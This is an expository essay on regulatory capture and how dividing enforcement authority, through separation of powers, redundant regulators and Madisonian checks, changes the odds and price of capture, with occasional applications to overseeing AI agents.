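# Separation of powers and polycentric governance as defenses against the capture of a single enforcer

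## Capture, and the ways of dividing an enforcer's authority

Separation of powers assigns the functions of government to different bodies. Typically one makes the rules, another applies them and a third judges disputes. Polycentric governance divides authority among many partly independent centres whose remits overlap, with none in overall control. One old argument for both is that they protect against capture, since whoever gains control of a sole enforcer has in effect escaped the rules.

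An enforcer is a body or official with the power to detect and punish breaches of rules, such as a banking supervisor, a mine inspectorate or the official who watches the gates of a shared irrigation canal. It can fail through capture, when payment, pressure, a shared outlook or control of its information leads it to serve those it polices or another narrow interest. It can also be outgrown, meaning that it is still honest but can no longer detect, understand or stop what it polices. Both dangers arise with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions over many steps. Their developers can use money and expertise to influence a regulator, and the agents may come to work in ways that no inspector can follow. Whether several independent bodies would police these agents better than one depends on which failure is more likely and how the bodies share the work.

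### What counts as capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his account, the industry buys regulation from a political party with votes and resources such as campaign contributions. Firms lack the state's power to coerce, and an industry can use that power to obtain four things: subsidies, barriers against new rivals, restraints on competing products, and fixed prices. Barriers are usually worth more to it than cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. The public outnumbers the industry but still loses, because any one measure costs each citizen too little to be worth finding out about.

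Stigler's best evidence came from the truck weight limits that every American state had in the early 1930s. The railways wanted tight limits because trucks competed with them. Stigler predicted looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long (so that trucks competed with them less) and where the roads were good. All three predictions held for four-wheeled trucks, and the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation in the limits among the 48 states. For six-wheeled trucks, they accounted for about a quarter.

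Stigler argued that criticising the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railways, for favouring the railways was like criticising a grocer for selling groceries. In his view, a different commission would need different political support, and commissioners whose rewards did not depend on pleasing the carriers. *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though the idea has been attributed to him since.

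Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that Stigler's followers found capture far too easily. Stigler held that scholars should infer a regulation's purpose from its effects, but every regulation redistributes money, so a scholar who looks for someone who gained will nearly always find one. Carpenter and Moss therefore define capture more narrowly, as regulation that industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward its own. To show capture, a scholar must state a model of the public interest that could be proved wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of the move. Much famous evidence fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railway president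 advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected it to adopt the railways' view as it aged. Writers have quoted the letter ever since, but it proves only that one interested observer expected capture, not that capture happened.

The legal scholar Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, would put the burden of proof on the agency. Most regulatory statutes tell an agency to protect the public as far as is reasonable, and firms generally want less protection than that. So when an agency consistently adopts what the firms propose, Shapiro would presume capture unless the agency could show otherwise. The stricter standard suits a historian, but the presumption seems more useful for somebody designing an institution, because the damage is usually done by the time anyone can prove intent.

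Capture also comes in degrees. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's conclusion to the same volume, defines the net value of a regulation as its benefits, minus its costs, minus the loss that capture causes. Capture is strong if that loss is so large that the public would be better off without the regulation, and weak if the regulation still does more good than harm. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most agencies suffer from weak capture at worst. The economist Sam Peltzman has likewise softened Stigler's thesis. By his account, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), rules that make drugs or banks safer may do good on balance and still favour large firms, which can afford to comply when small ones cannot.

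Stigler worried mostly about industries that acquire regulation. Carpenter and Moss think that what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, is more common today. It matters most for an enforcer because it consists largely of inaction, such as decisions not to inspect firms or bring cases. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, argues that such decisions are more exposed to capture than rulemaking is. An American agency that writes a rule must give public notice and take comments. An agency that decides not to enforce a rule does not have to do either, and courts have generally not reviewed these decisions since a 1985 Supreme Court ruling. Engstrom's example is the Justice Department, which chooses which whistleblowers' fraud suits to join. Before he assembled a large dataset of the suits, even the department's overseers in Congress had no overall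 picture of its choices.

### The routes to capture

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, lists several legal substitutes for bribes: an agency may depend on fees from the firms it supervises, firms may support legislators who then pressure the agency, and officials may hope for a better-paid job in the industry. The hope of a job can influence officials without any agreement, since an official who expects to apply to a bank in two years has reason to be pleasant to banks now. Firms can also use threats instead of rewards, since a regulator who would prefer to serve the public may still back down when firms threaten a lawsuit or a political campaign.

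Firms can also capture an enforcer more subtly through the information they supply, because enforcers often learn about an industry from the industry itself. Shapiro argues that firms can dominate the evidence before an agency so thoroughly that well-meaning officials choose what the firms favour. Kwak cites the work of Wendy Wagner, another legal scholar, on how administrative law's requirement that agencies consider every submission perversely allows an interest group to overwhelm them with complex ones.

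Officials can also be captured through a shared outlook, which writers call cognitive or cultural capture. The economist Willem Buiter, whom Kwak quotes, described officials who absorb the aims and perceptions of a vested interest "as if by osmosis". They went to the same universities as the people they supervise and meet them all week, and they come to believe sincerely, without being paid to, that what is good for the banks is good for the country.

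Research on capture offers plausible mechanisms and a modest number of documented cases, but little idea of how common it is. Engstrom distinguishes material capture, which works through interests, from non-material capture, which works through ideas, and finds the evidence thin for both. Concentrated interests often lose, sometimes spectacularly, which weakens the case for material capture. Non-material capture is difficult to tell apart from an industry winning an argument with its regulator. Kwak, who coined the term "cultural capture", concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that regulatory decisions have too many causes for anyone to isolate this one easily.

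Less has been written about enforcers being outgrown. Moss and Carpenter report the closest argument, by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, that in a field as complex as finance, ambiguous information and a lack of expertise can defeat even the most benevolent regulator. From outside, this looks just like capture, because policy keeps favoring the industry. But while splitting up a corrupt regulator may help, splitting up one that lacks expertise may leave several offices with fewer experts each, all more dependent on industry insiders. The Regulatory Review's *Old and New Capture* describes another problem, in which procedural requirements constrain regulators who are trying to serve the public.

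### Four ways to divide authority

The first way to divide an enforcer's authority is by function. The Minerals Management Service, the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010, lacked this division. As Shapiro recounts, it had to promote drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and also keep it safe, and strict safety enforcement would have slowed the drilling. Dividing by function would give those jobs to separate bodies. Court review is a more familiar example, and judges are harder to influence if they hold office for life. However, courts get involved late, and only when somebody with the right to sue does so.

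Authority can also be divided by territory or level, as between states and a federal government. This division is only as strong as the rule on which government prevails in a conflict. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank for charging late fees that her state's law forbade. While the case was pending, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator of national banks, proposed a regulation that classed late fees as interest, which put Citibank's late fees under South Dakota law alone. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the federal agency. Lawyers use the term preemption when a higher government's law displaces a lower one's, and it can leave a single enforcer in place of fifty.

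A third way is to have several bodies oversee the same conduct in the same place. Four federal agencies supervised American banks before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Kwak's account of this arrangement is discouraging, since all four relaxed the capital requirements for structured financial products, the complex securities at the centre of the crisis.

Finally, the governed may choose their enforcer. American banks could do this to a degree by changing their legal form. Leaving one authority for another, or for none, is called exit. In principle, exit punishes an enforcer that extorts or bungles, but it can also punish one that does its job. One of the four agencies, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, and Kwak describes it as apparently courting these "customers" with a promise of lax regulation.

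### Who has to agree

All four of these arrangements leave open what happens when the bodies disagree. Under joint consent, enforcement goes ahead only if every body agrees, as when a criminal conviction needs a legislature to have passed the law, a prosecutor to bring the charge and a court to convict. Under parallel enforcement, any one body can act alone. For example, a federal and a state agency may each be able to fine the same polluter without asking the other.

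Joint consent and parallel enforcement guard against opposite errors. An enforcer may fail to act against a real breach, as when a firm has bought its silence, or it may act abusively, as when a firm has bought its help against an innocent competitor. Joint consent makes abuse hard because one honest body can block it, but one captured body can also block a proper case. Under parallel enforcement, each body can act alone, so one honest body can bring a proper case even if the others are captured, but one captured body can also bring an abusive case.

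To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that each body has a 0.2 chance of being captured, independently of the others. A captured body does whatever its captor wants, whether ignoring a breach or punishing an innocent person, and an uncaptured body always decides correctly.

| Arrangement | Chance of failing to act | Chance of abusive action |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Three bodies, joint consent | 0.488 | 0.008 |
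| Three bodies, majority | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Three bodies, parallel enforcement | 0.008 | 0.488 |

Joint consent allows action against a guilty firm only if all three bodies are honest, which has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. The firm therefore has a 0.488 chance of going free, more than double the 0.2 chance with a single enforcer. Under parallel enforcement, it goes free only if all three bodies are captured, which has a chance of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. For abusive action the figures are reversed, with a chance of 0.008 under joint consent and 0.488 under parallel enforcement.

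Advocates of redundancy have tended to consider only one kind of error. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that adding spare units one at a time makes a system's chance of failure shrink geometrically (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable*, 2022). The parallel row shows this pattern for failures to act, whose probability falls from 0.2 with one body to 0.04 with two and 0.008 with three, but it also shows that wrongful action becomes more likely. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both errors and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of Challenger.

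The general mathematics comes from the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, who studied fallible managers choosing investment projects. If each of n members approves a project with probability p, and the project needs at least k approvals, then it passes with probability

h = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. Read "enforcement action" for "project", and k = n is joint consent while k = 1 is parallel enforcement. For a warranted action p is 0.8 in the example, and for an abusive one it is 0.2. Raising k always lowers h for both, so with a fixed number of members nobody can reduce one error by this means without increasing the other.

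The best k depends on the stakes. Sah and Stiglitz summarise these with a ratio, β, which is the share of bad proposals times the loss from approving one, divided by the share of good proposals times the gain from approving one. When β is 1 and members are equally prone to both errors, a majority is best. With the numbers above, their formula favours majority rule for any β between ¼ and 4, parallel enforcement below ¼, and joint consent above 4. Pausing an AI agent for an hour by mistake does little harm, and a pause might prevent something serious, which favours letting any one body order it. Permanently shutting down a company by mistake does far more harm, which favours requiring more bodies to agree.

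Mixed arrangements can reduce both failure to act and abusive action, as Sah and Stiglitz (1985) showed in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*. For example, four bodies can be split into two pairs, where either pair can act if both its members agree. If each body has a 0.2 chance of each error, the chance of failing to act falls to about 0.13 and the chance of abusive action to about 0.08. Enough layers would bring both errors close to zero, and the only obstacle is the cost of so many reviewers.

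That result depends heavily on the bodies being captured independently. If a common cause, meaning a single event or influence, captured either all three or none, every figure in the table would go back to 0.2. The example also assumes that each body behaves the same however many others there are. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected to earlier models of redundancy on this ground and built one in which agencies choose their own policies and levels of effort. Reviewers who know that others will check may check less themselves. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review* describes a model in which each veto holder reads proposals carefully only some of the time, so a bad one occasionally passes without a careful reading from anyone, and the outcome is worse than under a single decision-maker. In the table's terms, if relying on one another raised each body's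 chance of approving an abusive action from 0.2 to 0.6, requiring three signatures would stop slightly fewer abuses than requiring one from a careful official.

A proposal to divide an enforcer's authority among more bodies therefore has to specify who may act alone, who may block action, and which of the two errors is more acceptable.

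## The constitutional view: rival officials check one another

The American framers wanted each branch of government to be able to obstruct the others, and they wanted its officials to have selfish reasons to do so. Thomas Hobbes had warned in the seventeenth century that dividing sovereign power leads to civil war. The framers worried more about oppression by officials than about civil war, so they leaned towards requiring the branches to consent jointly.

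### Why nobody should hold two powers

The French judge Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that anyone who has power tends to abuse it and to push it as far as it will go. He thought good character would not prevent this, so "power should be a check to power".

Montesquieu divided the work of government into making laws, executing public decisions, and judging crimes and disputes, and he warned against letting one person or body hold two of these powers. A ruler who both makes and executes the laws can write tyrannical laws in order to use them tyrannically. A judge who also legislates can invent the law as he decides a case, so nobody can know in advance what is forbidden. A judge who also holds executive power can behave "with violence and oppression", because nobody else has to be convinced that his target is guilty. This last combination most closely resembles a modern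 enforcement agency that investigates a firm and then rules on its own charges.

Montesquieu thought that separate offices were not enough. Venice had one council to legislate, another to execute the laws and a third to judge, but all their members came from the same nobility, which he thought made them "almost one and the same power". Adding more people does not help by itself either. When the Romans wanted a written code of law, they suspended their other magistracies and gave ten men the whole power of the state, and the ten became as cruel as the king Rome had expelled. The Molossi, a people of ancient Greece, tried to limit their monarchy by having two kings, but this only weakened the state.

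Some of Montesquieu's remedies bear directly on capture. He wanted a hereditary house of nobles, but he saw that somebody might profit greatly by corrupting it over taxes. On such matters, he would let the nobles reject a proposal but never make or amend one, so a bribe could buy inaction from them but not a new law. He also wanted ordinary citizens to serve as judges for short periods, as jurors do, so that there would be no permanent body of judges. He wanted the legislature to grant money for one year at a time, since an executive with a permanent income no longer needs the legislature's consent.

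Montesquieu also limited the power to veto. He thought the executive should be able to reject laws, because otherwise the legislature would soon strip it of its authority. But the legislature should not be able to halt the executive, whose work often cannot wait, and should instead examine afterwards how the executive has carried out the laws. He saw that powers able to stop one another might reach a standstill. He replied that human affairs have to move, so the powers would be forced to move together, but this is more a hope than an argument.

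His model was England, which Fordham University's *Modern History Sourcebook* says he saw "in an overly idealized way". English ministers of the period bribed voters and members of the House of Commons to get a friendly majority. An executive can control a legislature this way without abolishing it. The historian M.J.C. Vile, quoted in the newsletter michaelgheller, describes this corruption as a way of uniting powers that should be divided.

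### Why boundaries on paper do not hold

In 1787 and 1788, critics of the proposed American constitution cited Montesquieu against it because it gave each branch some part in the work of the others. James Madison, one of its main framers, answered them in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay published under the name Publius.

Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 47*, agreed that all powers in the same hands were "the very definition of tyranny", whether one person or many held them, elected or not. But he thought the critics had misread Montesquieu. In the England that Montesquieu admired, the king could veto laws and appointed the judges, and the House of Lords was the highest court of appeal. Madison concluded that Montesquieu meant only that nobody who holds the whole of one power should also hold the whole of another. He then reviewed eleven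 state constitutions and found that all of them mixed the powers, including those that declared the powers must stay separate.

*The Federalist 48* (1788) goes further and argues that separation of powers cannot survive without some mixing. A constitution can define each branch's limits precisely, but Madison called such definitions "parchment barriers" and thought most of the states had relied on them too much. A branch that wants more power will exceed its limits unless another branch can check it, and to do so the other branch needs some share in the first one's work, such as a veto.

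He offered two states as evidence. Virginia's constitution forbade any branch from exercising another's powers, but Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that the legislature had taken over many disputes that belonged in court and was getting used to directing the executive. Judges and executive officials depended on the legislature for their pay, and some also for their jobs, so they were in no position to object. Jefferson thought the legislature's size was no protection, since "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one".

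In Pennsylvania an official council met in 1783 and 1784 to look for breaches of the constitution. It found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public, violated the right to trial by jury, altered judges' salaries that the constitution fixed, and often decided cases that belonged to the courts. The executive had also broken the rules. Madison blamed this partly on the war and partly on the legislature's wishes. He also blamed Pennsylvania's use of a committee as its executive, because members who were not individually responsible could take liberties.

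Madison's evidence is limited to two states that he chose himself, and Jefferson had led the branch that he described as the victim. The Pennsylvania findings are stronger evidence because both factions on the council accepted most of the facts. We can't tell from either case how often written limits hold, but both show how limits can fail without anyone repealing them, when the people who should object depend on the people breaking them.

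### The mechanism in Federalist 51

*The Federalist 51* (1788), which Hamilton also claimed but which was probably Madison's work, sets out what should replace the parchment.

The first requirement is separate appointment. Each branch needs "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. Applied strictly, this rule would require the people to elect the members of every branch, including judges, through unconnected channels. Madison allowed an exception for judges because they need special qualifications, and because a judge with a permanent post soon stops feeling dependent on whoever appointed him. Permanent tenure can therefore make up for a dependent appointment, at least if the judge did not already share the appointer's outlook.

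Madison thought that if the legislature could cut the salaries of the president or the judges, their independence in every other respect would be "merely nominal". He based this on the Virginia evidence and, presumably, on English experience.

A branch that is independent in both ways might still be helpless, so its members also need legal means to resist, such as a veto, and those means should match the danger. A public institute that may test an AI agent and publish the results, but cannot delay the agent's release, would meet the first two requirements but not this one.

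Finally, officials need a personal motive to use those means. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", and that an official's interest must be tied to the constitutional rights of the office. A president who enjoys being powerful will veto a bill that would weaken the presidency, and the public benefits whether or not he meant to help it. Madison saw the same method in ordinary administration, where offices are arranged to check one another. He still regarded elections as the main control on government, and called the other controls "auxiliary precautions".

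Federalism adds what Madison called a "double security". Americans first divide power between the national government and the states, and then each government divides its share among branches. A national official who overreaches faces rivals in his own government and in the state governments, which have their own elections and revenues. "Double" is a slight overstatement if one party or industry is strong at both levels, since it could then disable both protections.

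### Why a large republic is harder to dominate

These devices protect the branches from each other, but they do less against an outside group that wants the same thing from all of them. Madison had addressed that problem earlier, in *The Federalist 10* (1787). He defined a faction as a minority or majority of citizens who share a passion or interest opposed to other citizens' rights or to the community's lasting interests. He argued that no government can sensibly remove the causes of faction, because it would have to abolish liberty or give everyone the same opinions and interests, and people with different kinds and amounts of property will always want different things. He concluded that government can only control the effects of faction.

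A small republic has few distinct interests, so one of them is more likely to be a majority, and the members of that majority live close enough together to organise. Madison therefore proposed to "extend the sphere". He argued that in a larger republic a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppression, and that those who do share one will find it harder to discover their own strength and act together. People with dishonourable aims also distrust one another, and the distrust grows with the number whose agreement they need.

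Madison also argued that a large republic has more suitable candidates for each seat, because it needs fewer representatives relative to its population than a small one. Each representative also faces more voters, which makes it harder to win by bribery and similar tricks. He admitted that a representative with too many constituents would know too little about their circumstances.

Suppose each district has a 0.4 chance of supporting an unjust scheme, independently of the others, and the scheme passes if most districts support it. Its chance of passing is about 0.35 with three districts, 0.23 with thirteen and 0.02 with 101. If the chance in each district is 0.6 instead, the figures become 0.65, 0.77 and 0.98. Size therefore protects people only against schemes that each district would probably reject. This protection also depends on districts deciding independently, which was easier to assume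 when news travelled slowly.

Madison's argument has a larger gap when applied to capture. He devoted most of the essay to majority factions because he thought that a minority might obstruct the government and disturb society, but the majority would outvote it. George Stigler, however, argued that in regulation a small industry regularly beats the public that outnumbers it. If Stigler is right, a larger republic might even help the industry by spreading the cost of a favour over more people. Madison's remark about distrust still applies, though, because a scheme that requires the secret cooperation of forty officials is more likely to leak than one that requires four.

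### A formal version

Two centuries later, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) turned part of this into a model in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*. They treat a constitution as an incomplete contract, which sets out who decides but cannot specify every decision in advance. An executive and a legislature can use their discretion to take rents, meaning money or other benefits for themselves at the public's expense. Voters can threaten to remove these officials at the next election. Persson and colleagues argue that this threat is the main discipline on officials but is not enough on its own, and that separating powers helps only with the right checks and balances.

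An example with invented numbers shows why the threat falls short. Say that a single official controls a budget of 100 a year and values next year's money at 80 per cent of this year's. He can take everything now and lose his job, which is worth 100 to him. Or he can take a smaller amount r every year and stay in office, which is worth

r + 0.8r + 0.64r + … = r / (1 − 0.8) = 5r.

He will behave only if 5r is at least 100, so r must be at least 20. Voters who insist that he take less than 20 a year will get a worse result, because he will loot the treasury and leave.

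If two officials can each draw on the treasury without the other's permission, each could take everything that the other leaves. To prevent this, the voters have to tolerate an r for each official that satisfies 5r = 100 − r, or about 16.7. Together the two take 33.3, so the separation has made things worse. With three such officials, the total rises to about 43. Economists call this a common-pool problem, after the shared pasture that every herder has reason to overgraze. Persson and colleagues warned of it in an earlier version of the paper, *Separation of Powers and Accountability*.

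Joint agreement changes the result if it also sets the two bodies' interests against each other. In a procedure that Forteza and Pereyra (2017) take from Persson and colleagues in *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances*, the executive first decides the total amount of rents, and the legislature then decides how to split them. The legislature would keep the whole sum, so the executive, foreseeing this, has nothing to gain by allowing any rents. Its weaker position in the split therefore aligns its interests with the voters'. In the example, even a small salary would be enough to make the executive refuse, because the voters would dismiss it for a theft from which it got nothing. The total falls from 20 to zero. Forteza and Pereyra reach zero by a slightly different route, assuming that each body dislikes the other's rents.

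Separation of powers can also bring out information. Officials usually know better than voters what public services cost in a given year, so a single official can claim that every year is a hard one and pocket the difference. If the executive must confirm the claim but the legislature would keep any money gained by lying, the executive has no reason to go along with the lie. The abstract of the paper's 1997 working-paper version lists help in eliciting information as a second benefit of separation. This works only for facts that at least one of the bodies knows. If only a developer's employees understand its AI agent, even two agencies with completely opposed interests may both repeat the developer's account in good faith.

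The result of zero also fails if the two officials can make a side deal. If the legislature can reliably promise the executive half of the 100, the executive must weigh 50 now against the salary it would lose later. With the same discount rate, it will refuse only if its salary is above 12.5 a year. So the rule needs either well-paid officials or some obstacle to bargaining between them. The earlier version of the paper mentions the risk of collusion.

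The model also relies on voters who can see roughly what they are getting. This seems reasonable for roads and schools, but much less so for an inspection that never took place.

Evidence for the theory is indirect. *The Size and Scope of Government* (Persson and Tabellini, 1998) predicted that presidential systems would have lower rents than parliamentary ones, but also fewer public goods and less redistribution, and therefore smaller governments. With controls for economic and social differences, data from many countries around 1990 strongly supported the prediction about size. But a government can be small because its officials steal less or because it provides less, and we can't tell which from its size alone.

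### From the office to the motive

Madison's argument depends on officials caring about the power of their institution. Some surely do, since a senator in a powerless senate has little to offer. But a senator who defends the senate against a popular president suffers all the political damage himself, while the other senators share the benefit. A president who defends the presidency keeps nearly all of the benefit. The motive is therefore likely to be strongest in offices with a single occupant and weak in large assemblies, whatever their legal powers.

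Parties make this worse. Madison expected many different factions, none of which could easily control the whole government. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that American politicians now compete mainly as members of parties rather than branches. In the economists' model, a shared party helps an executive and a legislature collude, because they expect to work together for years and can return each other's favours. Career ambitions can have a similar effect, since an official who hopes for a job with a firm or a promotion from the president has less reason to defend his present office.

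Building the conflict into the rules is therefore safer than relying on officials' pride in their institutions. Persson and colleagues in effect do this, since their model requires only that the executive know the legislature will not share, whether or not the executive cares about the constitution.

The public's support for the checks is uncertain too. Forteza and Pereyra discuss Latin American presidents who weakened the checks on themselves with voters' approval. In Venezuela in 1999, 72 per cent of voters backed Hugo Chávez's constitution, which abolished one chamber of the legislature and gave the president some of its powers. Similar changes won 64 per cent of the vote in Ecuador in 2008 and 61 per cent in Bolivia in 2009.

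In their model, voters choose between keeping the checks, under which a conservative legislature blocks reform and nobody takes rents, and granting the president special powers, under which the reform happens and the president takes as much as he can. Let q be the voters' estimate of the chance that the country needs the reform, and let K be the harm that they expect from the rents, measured so that having the wrong policy costs 1. Keeping the checks has an expected cost of q. Special powers cost (1 − q) + K, since the reform may turn out to be a mistake and the rents are certain. If the president would call for reform in any case, so that his words tell them nothing, the voters should grant the powers when

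q > (1 + K) / 2.

If K is 0.4, voters need to be more than 70 per cent sure that the country needs the reform. Voters who give up the checks may therefore understand what they are losing. This is a problem for Madison, because he meant his precautions to supplement the people's control of the government, and here the people use that control to remove them.

The economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is even more troubling for anyone who hopes that checks will prevent capture. As Forteza and Pereyra summarise it, checks that stop politicians from enriching themselves also make them cheap for a rich elite to bribe. A poor majority may prefer a president who steals openly, because the elite would have to pay him more to abandon policies that help the poor. Forteza and Pereyra object that this fits left-wing presidents but not the 1990s, when voters gave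 special powers to presidents whose market reforms the elites supported. Their objection limits how much the theory explains, but it doesn't refute the point that rules against self-enrichment are not enough to prevent capture if outsiders can still bribe politicians.

### How equal the branches have to be

Madison thought that the legislature necessarily predominates in a republic, so the branches could not be equally strong. The legislature controls the money, and its powers are so broad that it can hide an encroachment in a complicated law, whereas overreach by an executive or a court would be easy to notice. His remedy was to split the legislature into two chambers with different methods of election, and to strengthen the executive. He doubted that an absolute veto would be adequate, because a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary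 ones. He suggested giving the weaker chamber a reason to support the president's rights.

The argument holds only if the weakest body can keep its members, budget and legal powers for long enough to matter when the strongest attacks it. Montesquieu's scheme barely meets this standard for the courts, whose power he described as "in some measure next to nothing". Presidents Alberto Fujimori of Peru and Carlos Menem of Argentina manipulated the membership of their supreme courts to gain control over the judiciary. In the United States, *Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the president's power to dismiss members of commissions that Congress meant to be independent.

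Madison may also have been wrong about which branch to fear most, or his ranking may have gone out of date, since the executive was the stronger party in all of these cases. The designer of a set of checks has to guess who will be strongest later and strengthen the others in advance. Montesquieu saw how hard this was with the army. He thought it had to answer to the executive, because soldiers despise assemblies and respect their officers, but that left the legislature with only legal powers against an armed rival. He proposed that the legislature be free to disband a standing army whenever it pleased, and that the soldiers live among the people, without separate barracks or fortresses.

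## The economic view: splitting regulators changes the price of buying them

Madison relied on officials' ambition to keep the branches of government apart. Two centuries later, some economists asked how much an outsider would have to pay to buy an official, and whether dividing the official's job raises or lowers that price. Laffont and Tirole (1989), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, explain why this analysis has to assume that officials' goals may differ from those of a constitution's founders. If their goals were identical, limits on officials' authority would only get in the way, and separation of powers would have no purpose.

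### The price of silence

Most of this work builds on a model that the economist Jean Tirole published in 1986. A principal at the top, such as a legislature, deals with a firm at the bottom that knows its own true costs, but the principal cannot see them. A supervisor between the two, here a regulator, sometimes finds evidence of those costs. He can hide this evidence but not forge it, and the firm can pay him to hide it.

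Suppose the government wants a road that one firm could build for 88. The government knows only that the cost might be as high as 100, so it offers 100. The firm keeps the extra 12, which economists call an information rent because it comes from knowing something the government doesn't. If the regulator proves that the road costs 88, the government will pay only 88, so his silence is worth 12 to the firm.

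A bribe usually loses some of its value on the way, since both sides have to hide it. Let S be what silence is worth to the firm, k the share of a bribe that the regulator actually gets to enjoy, and r his reward for reporting. Collusion does not pay when

r > k × S.

Economists call this the collusion-proofness condition. If k is 1, the reward has to exceed 12, which would use up all that the government saves by learning the truth. If k is 0.75, any reward above 9 is enough. Firms can make a payment more effective. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows that a firm may do better by promising a good job later than by paying a bribe, because everyone can see whether it hires the regulators who were lenient.

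The government can also reduce S by giving less work to firms that report high costs. A low-cost firm earns its rent by pretending its costs are high, so this makes the pretence less profitable. The public then gets fewer roads, even though nobody has paid a bribe. In these models the government does best by always meeting the condition, so bribery never happens, but the threat of capture still costs the public money through rewards and overcautious policy. Finding few bribery cases is therefore weak evidence that the threat is small.

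### Two regulators with the same evidence

Suppose that k is 1 and that two regulators hold the same evidence against the firm. Either can report it, and the first to do so earns r. A single report would cost the firm 12, so the firm has to buy both regulators, and their silence is worth at most 12 in total. It therefore cannot pay each of them more than 6, and a reward just above 6 will make at least one of them report.

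Suppose instead that a case goes ahead only if both regulators support it, and that each earns a reward r if it succeeds. The firm needs only one to refuse, so it can offer the full 12 to whichever is cheaper. The reward must again exceed 12, and the government now has to pay it to both regulators.

| Arrangement | Reward that keeps the regulators honest | Government's total payment |
|---|---|---|
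| One regulator | above 12 | about 12 |
| Two, either can report | above 6 | about 6 |
| Three, any can report | above 4 | about 4 |
| Two, both must agree to act | above 12 each | about 24 |

Parallel enforcement does very well in this example, partly because the only firm in it is guilty and wants to avoid enforcement. Parallel enforcement also makes abusive action easier, but Tirole's model excludes such action by assuming that nobody can forge evidence.

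The example also assumes that the two regulators don't make a deal with each other. If they agree to share whatever they receive, they will compare the single reward r with the 12 that the firm can pay them together, so r must again exceed 12. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, calls this assumption naive and the major weakness of such arguments, including his own. Perfect collusion between the regulators would bring back the case of a single regulator. He adds that a government can make collusion harder by controlling what each regulator learns, since people bargain badly when they aren't sure what the other side knows. But these extra precautions make separation less valuable.

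### Two regulators with different evidence

Laffont and Martimort developed the best-known version of the argument in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999). It depends more on secrecy than on the number of regulators. In their model, each of two regulators observes a different piece of the firm's private information and may secretly offer to hide what he has found in return for a payment. When he makes the offer, he doesn't know what the other regulator has learned, so he doesn't know how much his own silence is worth to the firm.

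To see why this helps the government, suppose that a firm has secretly low costs for both fuel and labour, which earn it a rent of 12 (the numbers are invented). If the government learns about one of them, the rent falls to 5, and if it learns about both, the rent disappears. A single regulator who finds evidence of both can sell his silence for 12. If he finds evidence of only one, he can sell his silence for 7, the difference between 12 and 5. The government has to match these amounts to get him to report what he finds.

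Suppose instead that one regulator monitors fuel and another monitors labour, and each expects the other to report anything he finds. The fuel regulator's silence is worth 7 to the firm if the labour regulator has found nothing, but only 5 if he has found something, because the firm will then lose the first 7 anyway. The fuel regulator doesn't know which is true, so he can ask for a bribe of no more than 5 if he wants to be sure the firm will accept. A reward just above 5 therefore keeps him honest. The government pays about 10 instead of 12 when both regulators find evidence, and about 5 instead of 7 when only one does.

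Laffont gives the intuition in another way. When one regulator reports what he knows, he reduces the bribe the other could get for staying silent. A single regulator doing both jobs would count this as his own loss and want compensation for it. Two separate regulators ignore the losses they cause each other, so the government benefits by not having to pay that compensation.

This result depends on Laffont and Martimort's stated assumption that each regulator makes only "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its characteristics. They found that the result still holds if the firm's preferences or the order of moves change, as long as this assumption does too. Without this assumption, the fuel regulator in the example might gamble and ask for 7. If the firm refuses, he can still report his evidence and collect his reward of 5, so he loses nothing by asking. To prevent this, the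 government would have to pay each regulator 7, or 14 when both find evidence, which is more than it would pay a single regulator.

The gamble becomes unattractive if a refused offer is dangerous, for instance because the firm might denounce the regulator who made it. If there is a 0.2 chance that the labour regulator has found something, asking for 7 brings an extra 2 with probability 0.8 and a penalty with probability 0.2. The penalty has to exceed 8 before the regulator will prefer the safe offer. So the argument seems to depend on an honest prosecutor who punishes officials for soliciting bribes.

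It also helps if each regulator expects the other to be honest. If each expects the other to take a bribe, the firm can pay both just under 6 and still gain, and a reward of 5 would not stop them from accepting. A reward above 6 would, but then separation saves the government nothing when both find evidence.

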